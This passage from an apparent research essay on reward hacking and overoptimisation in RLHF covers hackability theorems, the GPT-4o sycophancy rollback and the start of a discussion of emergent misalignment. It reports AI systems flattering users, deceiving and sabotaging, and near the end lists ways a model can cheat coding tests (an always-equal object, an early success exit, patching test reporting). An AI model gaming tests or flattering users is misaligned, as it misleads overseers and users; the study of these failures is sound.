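Another approach is pessimism, which means lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should therefore return a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a form of pessimism improves on plain best-of-n, though in a simplified setting that the paper calls unrealistic.

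The simplest pessimistic rule uses the judges' lowest score. Suppose two judges each overrate one answer in a thousand, independently. Both overrate the same answer only once in a million, so developers can search about a thousand times as widely for the same risk. If the judges share half of their mistakes, both overrate about one answer in 2,000, and developers can search only about twice as widely. As with averaging, the benefit depends almost entirely on how many errors the judges share.

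Developers can also stop optimising early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had little effect beyond that of early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty just made the score settle sooner, although they suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. Without a gold scorer, it is hard to know when to stop.

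Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of preference data. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the others. If K is the limit on KL divergence, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

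σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If every answer suits the prompt (p = 1), 90,000 comparisons can support about 12.1 nats of optimisation and a gain of at most 4.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise these figures only to 14.4 nats and 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the limit K in line with log(pM), because a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimisation. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as log n, ten times as many comparisons justify making n about ten times as large.

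They tested the formula's shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But p is hard to measure for a real model, so the formula predicts how fast the limit should grow better than it predicts where the limit should be. This is the kind of limit Ashby described for selection, because it depends on how much information the labels supply and not on the number of possible scores.

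### Giving the scorer another turn

Retraining the reward model comes closest to restoring Ashby's alternating game. Developers collect new judgements of the current policy's answers, including those the old reward model overrated, and fit a new reward model to these judgements.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons. It argues that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers gives an inconsistent estimate once the policy has moved, so more data of the same kind will not correct it. The method gives more weight to the old answers that the current policy is more likely to write. Retraining this way every few updates clearly improved results in summarisation and chat. But reweighting cannot help with a kind of answer that never occurred in the old data.

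Gao and colleagues estimated the value of fresh judgements from their own curve. If developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the final gold score should be

G = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

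*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. After one round, heavy optimisation drove the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, though a little overoptimisation remained. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, roughly in line with the logarithm.

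The details fit Gao and colleagues' calculation less well, which assumes that each round continues from the policy the previous round produced. Wolf and colleagues got their worst results when they did this, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their best and most reliable method restarted from the original policy each round and trained the new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Long rounds may partly explain the poor results. Each had 6,000 training steps, enough for the policy to pass its peak, and a badly overoptimised policy proved hard to repair.

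Retraining thus gives R another move, but D makes thousands of small moves between retrainings. Ashby's prey responds to every attack, and a reward model would have to be retrained far more often to do the same. Unlike the prey, developers can throw away a spoiled policy and start again, but they lose this advantage once they have released the policy and people have acted on its answers.

The restored game also needs reliable labels. In these experiments the gold model supplied them, and they were correct by definition. People are less reliable, and if an answer fools them for the same reason that it fooled the reward model, retraining on their labels will reinforce the mistake. Even with perfect labels the game might never end, since Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that only a very restricted class of proxies is safe from exploitation by every policy.

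## A cleaning robot with an imperfect reward, and the theorem behind it

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising a proxy reward can lower the true reward. They introduce the problem with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is the set of rooms the robot cleans, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. There are eight policies, few enough to check by hand.

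### Eight policies and 28 pairs

Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Ties don't count as reversals, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score when one is better, or different scores when they are equally good.

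Suppose cleaning each room is really worth 1, but the proxy gives 2.5 for the kitchen and 1 each for the attic and bedroom. The true reward has four possible totals (0, 1, 2 and 3), and the proxy has six (0, 1, 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5). By Ashby's count the proxy has more variety, 2.6 bits against 2. It is still hackable, because it scores cleaning only the kitchen above cleaning the attic and bedroom, 2.5 to 2, when the true values are 1 and 2.

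This is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of policies. Both rewards are highest when the robot cleans all three rooms, so a robot with plenty of time will do what its owner wants. But if the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms together, and the robot has time to clean only the kitchen or the other two, it will clean the kitchen and leave two rooms dirty.

The table compares this proxy with four others that Skalse and colleagues discuss. Rewards are in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

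| True reward | Proxy | Possible totals (true, proxy) | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 1, 1** | 1, 1, 2.5 | 4, 6 | Kitchen scores above attic and bedroom |
| **1, 1, 1** | 1, 1, 0 | 4, 3 | None |
| **1, 1, 1** | 1, 0, 0 | 4, 2 | Attic scores above bedroom and kitchen |
| **1, 1.5, 2** | 1, 1, 1 | 8, 4 | None |
| **1, 1.5, 3** | 1, 1, 1 | 8, 4 | Attic and bedroom score above kitchen |

The last two rows have identical numbers of totals, but only one of the proxies is hackable, so a designer cannot use the number of totals to tell which proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that leaving out details is fine as long as they matter less, all together, than any single thing the proxy includes.

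Hackability also depends on which policies are available. Suppose each room is worth 1 and the robot has only three settings, "clean nothing", "kitchen only" and "all three", with true values of 0, 1 and 3. A proxy that scores only the attic gives them 0, 0 and 1. It has only two distinct values where the true reward has three, but it never reverses the true order, so it isn't hackable here as it was when the robot could choose any set of rooms.

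### When the robot can mix its policies

Now let the robot choose among its three settings at random each day. The attic proxy becomes hackable, and the reason applies to almost any proxy:

1. The true reward and the proxy agree that "all three" is best and that nothing is worse than "clean nothing".
2. Cleaning only the kitchen every day has a true value of 1. Cleaning everything on a third of days and nothing on the rest has the same true value.
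3. By the proxy, cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0, the same as cleaning everything on no days at all.
4. These two shares of days, a third and zero, are different, so take the share halfway between them. Cleaning everything on a sixth of days has a proxy value of 1/6, which is higher than the kitchen's 0, but a true value of 0.5, which is lower than the kitchen's 1.

Step 4 can be avoided only if the two shares are equal for every policy, in which case the proxy ranks all policies in the true order. With fixed settings, a proxy only needs to rank the totals correctly. Once the robot can mix settings, the averages depend on the sizes of the scores, so the proxy's score for "kitchen only" has to be exactly a third of the way from its score for "clean nothing" to its score for "all three".

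Skalse and colleagues' main theorem extends this to policies that choose actions state by state. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same, and two rewards are equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. A policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy that sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities can produce. If an environment has finitely many states and actions and the policy set contains an open set, then by the theorem any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other must be equivalent.

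The proof relies on a policy's reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state:

J(π) = Σ r(s, a) · F_π(s, a)

F_π(s, a) counts those visits, with later ones discounted. Because the sum is linear in the visit counts, policies with equal true reward lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two surfaces through a policy are tilted differently, they cross there, and some nearby policies have higher true reward but lower proxy reward. An open set around the policy includes some of these, so the two rewards rank them against it in opposite orders. Ruling out such reversals requires the surfaces to coincide, and linearity extends this result to the rest of the policy set.

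Restricting training to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also holds if the policy must be almost deterministic, taking one action with at least 99.99% probability in every state.

### Finite sets and a correction

Skalse and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for finite policy sets, that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies that the true reward ranks differently must tie before they can swap places. At the first such tie, the changed reward is no longer equivalent to the true one, but it hasn't reversed the order of any pair. The proof also shows that the path can avoid trivial rewards.

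In the cleaning example, if the proxy scores the attic and bedroom at 1 each, the kitchen's score can be anything from 0 to 2 without a reversal. At 2 the kitchen ties with the other two rooms combined, and at 2.5 it outscores them. This margin for error shrinks quickly if the robot can also clean rooms with probabilities between 0 and 1.

| Probabilities allowed for each room | Number of policies | Kitchen scores without a reversal |
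|---|---|---|
| **0 or 1** | 8 | 0 to 2 |
| **Steps of 1/10** | 1,331 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| **Steps of 1/100** | 1,030,301 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| **Anything from 0 to 1** | Infinite | Exactly 1 |

The finite theorem originally required only two policies that behave differently. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues point out in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) that this condition is too weak. With exactly two policies, a proxy can order them correctly, order them wrongly or score them equally, and none of these is the in-between proxy whose existence the theorem guarantees. The same problem arises whenever all the policies' visit counts lie on one line, for example if the robot can only clean the whole house on 0%, 50% or 100% of days. The corrected theorem excludes these sets of policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the omission minor, and it doesn't affect the theorem about open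 sets.

### Errors in the model of the world

Bhamidipaty and colleagues themselves study a different kind of error. An agent that plans with a world model, a learned prediction of how its surroundings respond to its actions, may find a plan that works in the model but fails in reality, even if its reward is perfect. They call a world model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality.

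Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't extend to world models, because a policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead compare the gradients of predicted and real value, which are the directions in which small changes to the policy raise each value most steeply. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small step can raise the predicted value and lower the real one. If they point in the same direction everywhere, predicted and real value put all policies in the same order. So on any policy set containing an open set, every non-trivial world model is exploitable unless its predicted values put the policies in exactly the same order as their real values. The theorem about rewards is a special case of this result.

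There is no matching guarantee for finite sets. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns the reward in both of two states, another in neither, and a third in only one. The three policies rank in the same order under every possible world model, so no inequivalent model exists, safe or unsafe. This failure is less worrying than it sounds, because no model in the example can mislead the agent about which policy is better.

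They also offer a weaker standard, which ignores a reversal unless the real and predicted gaps both exceed some tolerance ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state (measured as total variation distance). No reversal is then larger than ε as long as the agent's effective planning horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

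When ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends H to only 101 steps.

### Finite tables and trainable policies

Ashby's tables resemble the finite case. Their designer can inspect every cell, just as the robot's owner can compare all 28 pairs, and a coarse proxy may be good enough. A neural network resembles the open set, because training can change its weights by tiny amounts and each change shifts the probabilities of many outputs.

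The resemblance isn't exact. Specifying every possible policy for a language model would take a separate probability for each next token after each possible text, far more numbers than any network has weights. The policies that a network can represent are therefore a thin slice of all policies and contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind allow a nontrivial proxy that never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, while others don't. If the robot either cleans everything or mixes "kitchen only" with "clean nothing", it has infinitely many policies, but the attic proxy still never reverses the ranking of any two.

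However, the argument about gradients can be applied directly to the weights. If the gradients of the proxy reward and the true reward aren't exactly aligned at some setting of the weights, some small change to the weights raises one reward and lowers the other. With billions of weights and a proxy learned from examples, exact alignment would be very unlikely. Computers store weights with limited precision, so the number of policies is finite, but the table above suggests that such a fine grid would leave the proxy very little room for error.

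*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to the requisite variety argument. It contends that hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. It builds on economic work showing that employees shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. It also argues that as AI agents acquire more tools, the share of their work that anyone evaluates falls towards zero.

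Missing dimensions are a real problem, but the cleaning robot shows that a proxy can include every dimension and still be hackable. Among the eight fixed policies, a proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, while one that scores all three rooms but overvalues the kitchen is hackable. If the robot can randomize with any probabilities, both are hackable. Adding dimensions or possible scores to a proxy helps only if the weights on them are right.

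### How much a reversal matters

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. One reversal is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the reversal and however unlikely training is to reach it. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would score such a policy badly. The definition also doesn't distinguish between a proxy that does harm from the start and one that helps for a long time first, as the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments did. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating a trained policy before deploying it.

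Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the 2022 definition too restrictive. In *Correlated Proxies*, they start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

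Suppose the robot's base policy picks one of its eight sets of rooms at random, so that it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. The proxy with the overvalued kitchen then has a correlation of 0.90 with the true reward. Cleaning all three rooms maximizes the proxy, so the proxy isn't hackable by this definition. But if training stopped at "kitchen only", the proxy reward would have risen from 2.25 to 2.5 while the true reward fell from 1.5 to 1, which would be reward hacking under both definitions.

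Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. If ρ is the correlation, and gains are in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. It penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. For the robot that cleans all three rooms, χ² is 7, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.42 rooms (the actual gain is 1.5). For "kitchen only", the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any gain.

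The bound suggests a training method that subtracts a penalty based on χ². The penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for instance, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

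| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic control (thousands)** | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| **Pandemic restrictions** | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| **Insulin dosing (thousands)** | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| **Language model** | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| **Tomato-watering robot** | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty still lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, self-driving cars blocked a motorway on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. The results with the penalty use the best penalty strength for each setting, which designers would find harder to choose without access to the true reward. For the language model, the usual KL penalty did nearly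 as well as this one, at 16.81.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a "hacking gap", the reward model's average error on the answers the policy selects. The gap detects overrated answers but doesn't show whether they are bad. The kitchen proxy overrates both "kitchen only", a poor choice, and "all three", the best possible choice, by 1.5.

Another option is to repair the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) propose a way to do this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They collect people's preferences between the behaviour of the proxy's best policy and that of a reference policy, then learn a correction to add to the proxy. If a person prefers a clean attic and bedroom to a clean kitchen, designers could either raise the scores of the first two rooms or lower the kitchen's. The method favours lowering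 scores because they assume that most harmful errors are scores that are too high. In their tests, it needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. For the robot with eight fixed policies, reducing the kitchen's score from 2.5 to 2 would remove the only reversal, but if the robot could clean each room with any probability, the score would have to be exactly 1.

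## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The owner of the cleaning robot knows what each room is worth and can compare all eight policies. OpenAI had neither advantage when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. After the update, the chatbot began to flatter users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means that a model agrees with or praises users when it should correct or challenge them.

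### Five days in April

OpenAI explained the episode in two 2025 posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave a fuller account on 2 May.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

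OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the signals' relative weights affect how the models behave. The update combined changes to how training used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

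OpenAI did not give the weights, but a small one can be enough. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

0.1(1 − w) − 0.6w = 0.1 − 0.7w

The honest answer loses its lead once w, the weight on ratings, exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty has a weight λ of 0.01. With no weight on ratings, the optimal policy gives the honest answer about 22,000 times as often as the flattering one. With 20% of the weight on ratings, it gives the flattering answer about 55 times as often as the honest one. Adding ratings gives the scorer a second signal, and so more variety by Ashby's count, but makes it worse at its job because it now scores the flattering answer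 higher.

### What the tests could detect

Before the release, OpenAI's usual offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which gave some users the new model and others the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process included no evaluation for it. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

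The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people rate flattery highly, both the reward and the test will score a flattering model highly. The offline evaluations were more independent of the reward, but none of them measured sycophancy.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gives a less favorable account of the decision. Four employees say that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both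 accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but it matters whether the company lacked the information or had it and discounted it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that management approved the release to prioritise engagement, and that the restored version also had sycophancy problems. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the investigation, describes earlier signs in March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

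### Three candidates for the disturbance

To apply the law of requisite variety, we have to identify what disturbed ChatGPT. There are at least three reasonable answers, each with a different regulator.

| Disturbances (D) | Regulator (R) | Variety before allowing for repeats | When developers could list them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users' prompts** | The policy | 29 bits, if each weekly user sends one distinct message | Never fully, only in samples |
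| **Changes to the training rewards and data** | The launch review | 3 bits, for three changes that are each on or off | Before training |
| **The policy's new outputs** | The reward signals | Up to 8,300 bits, for an answer of 500 tokens | After training, and only in samples |

People presumably asked ChatGPT much the same things on 23 April as on 25 April, but the policy's answers had changed, so prompts alone can't explain what happened.

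The changes to training are a better explanation. Three changes allow eight combinations, or three bits of variety. Testing the old model and then each change alone covers four of these, but not the combination of all three. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but with tests that could not reveal the problem. Three bits also understates the variety, since the weight on a reward can take any value, not just on or off. If the training changes are the explanation, then the reward mixture, which was supposed to regulate the policy, is itself the disturbance.

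The new outputs affected users, but nobody could have listed them when choosing the rewards, because training creates them, partly by finding answers that the reward signals score too highly.

The choice also affects whether the regulator had enough responses. At the launch review, OpenAI could release the update or withhold it, which is 1 bit of variety. Against 3 bits of training changes, the simple formula leaves at least 2 bits, or four outcomes. But withholding always leaves users with the old model, so that one response works against every bad combination of changes. OpenAI considered withholding the update. If its tests gave the same result for a flattering model and a candid one, however, a decision based on them carried no information about which one it was releasing. Ashby's limit on the regulator as a channel of communication is therefore more useful here than a count of responses.

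### Where the sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is harder to measure than temperature, because agreeing with someone is often right. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared eight models with people. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%. The models also judged 2,000 Reddit posts in which people had asked if they were in the wrong and been told that they were. On average, the models sided with the poster in 42% of cases. When one poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

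*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human preferences reward such behaviour. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid, in 41,783 items from three preference datasets. The model's grades matched human verdicts about 92% of the time in checks on 398 examples. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

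| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Gap overall | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | Members of the public | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| **Community Alignment** | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Most of the agreement people preferred was harmless, since gaps were often large where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured validation of moral claims that the grader considered invalid. Of the three groups, they are probably the most similar to people giving a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT. The results seem to depend heavily on who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging.

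A small preference can become a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula for the change. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false claim. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/λ) over those answers, m₀ the same average over the other answers, and Z the average over all of them. Under the optimal policy, the share of agreeing answers changes by

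p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Suppose agreeing always earns 0.5 more reward than correcting the user. The table shows how often the trained model agrees.

| Starting share (p) | Trained with λ = 1 | Trained with λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 62% | 88% |
| **1%** | 1.6% | 6.9% |

A model that is already confident of the facts therefore changes much less. The formula also implies that a cautious trial run, with a high λ, can mislead testers about whether training will increase agreement. Suppose corrections always score 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other 1% score 5. Corrections then score higher on average, and if half of the model's answers agree at the start, training with λ at 10 slightly reduces that share. With λ at 1, the rare high scores raise it to 70%. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and caused the model's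 behaviour to drift in every configuration tested.

However, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found evidence against blaming preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For one model, OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came from a later stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

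These results weaken the general claim that human preferences make models sycophantic, but they don't contradict OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The open models weren't trained on ratings from a chatbot's users. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so preferences may have had an indirect effect. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

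Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two further sources. They trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. One rubric for social harmony, written by another model, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained with rubrics that emphasised the opposite values. The effect is modest, given that the researchers chose 20 values likely to produce it.

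Personal information had a larger effect. Putting a paragraph describing the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often the problem arises in real conversations. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A remembered profile is another disturbance that none of the three lists clearly includes.

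### Drawing the line around D

A defender of Ashby could reply that he expected this difficulty. Ashby assigns uncertainty about the initial state of a system's parts to D, so GPT-4o's unknown tendencies can count as part of D, along with the prompts and the training changes. He also grants that there are often several equally satisfactory ways to separate a very large system from its disturbances. In a herd of cattle, where the animals are more loosely connected than the limbs of a single animal, someone studying part of the herd could treat the remaining animals as a source of disturbance or include them in the system. But Ashby insists that scientists must draw some line, because otherwise they can make no definite statement.

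He adds that moving the line sometimes does not significantly affect the conclusions. That is plausible for cattle, but training ties a policy very closely to its rewards. With GPT-4o, moving the line changes the variety of D from 3 bits to 8,300 bits and replaces one regulator with another. The claim that OpenAI lacked requisite variety may be true for one choice of D and R but not for another, so anyone who makes it has to specify both.

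A different reply is to stop trying to list the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica calls the variety of possible perturbations unlimited and recommends maximising a system's internal variety so that it is as well prepared as possible. If "unlimited" is taken literally, the law no longer works, even in the version with the buffering constant K. If V(D) is infinite while V(R) and K are finite, V(E) must also be infinite, so no finite regulator could keep anything within limits. Yet a thermostat keeps a room's temperature within limits, because one response deals with endlessly many slightly different draughts. K is then infinite too, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the formula gives no bound.

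The entropy version works better when the list of disturbances is endless. If the first disturbance occurs half the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, D has an entropy of only 2 bits, so a modest regulator might be enough. But this calculation requires the frequencies, and developers don't have them for a new model's outputs before training.

Developers can use a partial list of the situations a regulator must handle to prove that it is inadequate, but never that it is adequate. In Ashby's example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives. More subjects can raise that minimum but cannot lower it. Developers could have shown a weakness in the thumbs-up reward with just two users, one with a sound business plan and one with a ruinous plan, who are both delighted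 to hear that their plan is brilliant. If both give the same rating, the model cannot learn from that reward to respond to them differently.

Even this test requires choosing an essential variable, E. If E is user satisfaction, the right response to both plans is praise, so they count as one disturbance, but if E is good advice, they need different responses and count as two. OpenAI's launch tests measured satisfaction and various skills but not sycophancy, so even a complete list of prompts would not have helped unless someone had also checked whether the praise was deserved.

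Ashby can accommodate the missing variable because he allows E to have several components. A thermostat might have to keep the temperature between 36 and 37 °C most of the time and also recover from a large displacement within a minute. Someone still has to choose each essential variable before regulation begins. OpenAI's Model Spec had in effect chosen this one, but the launch process did not measure it. Ashby imagines comparing the temperature records of two water baths and buying the one with the steadier line. A steady record of user satisfaction would not show whether the unmeasured variable was also within bounds.

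The advice to maximise internal variety doesn't solve this problem either. OpenAI had just added a reward signal, which made things worse. Another measurement of the outcome would have helped more.

### Rollback and the new launch rules

OpenAI could restore the old model without needing a list of possible failures. Doing so undoes everything an update changed, including changes nobody anticipated, much as a cash machine's refusal covers every wrong code. Ashby would call this regulation by error, since the problem had to reach users first. It worked within days because the failure was obvious. A subtler one might have gone unnoticed for months. A rollback also only returns sycophancy to the old model's level, without eliminating it.

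In its second post, OpenAI promised several changes to how it approves updates:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process.
- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- Spot checks by experts would carry more weight, and some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
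- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The new evaluations add a component to E, and the rule about qualitative evidence lets an expert's unease stop a release. The alpha phase lets volunteers report problems that no test covers, although those who enjoy flattery may not report it. OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything and would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use.

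In its first post, OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction and offer more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a quick rating, but users can stay satisfied with a flattering model for a long time. Letting users ask for blunter answers may well help those who want them. If personalisation also means giving the model a profile of the user, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that it could make sycophancy worse.

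## A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere

The thumbs-up reward favoured flattery, and GPT-4o flattered people more. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stranger result of a faulty reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on coding tasks where cheating earned reward, and it began to deceive and sabotage in situations unrelated to those tasks.

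### Insecure code and bad character

Researchers already knew that narrow training can have wide effects. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training examples. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

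They also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model showed no broad misalignment in their tests. They suggested that an assistant who writes insecure code for a teacher need not be malicious, while one who gives it to an unsuspecting user probably is.

These models imitated examples chosen for them. The Anthropic study tested whether the same thing could happen when a model learns bad behaviour from its own rewards.

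### How the model came to cheat

According to Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Anthropic found it very hard to get Claude to discover the cheats unaided. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore told the model about the cheats, either by continuing its pretraining on synthetic documents that described them, such as invented articles and blog posts, or by describing them in the prompt. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute using about 70,000 such documents, as they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

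A program could cheat in three ways. It could return an object that registers as equal to anything, exit with the success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changes how the testing software reports its results.

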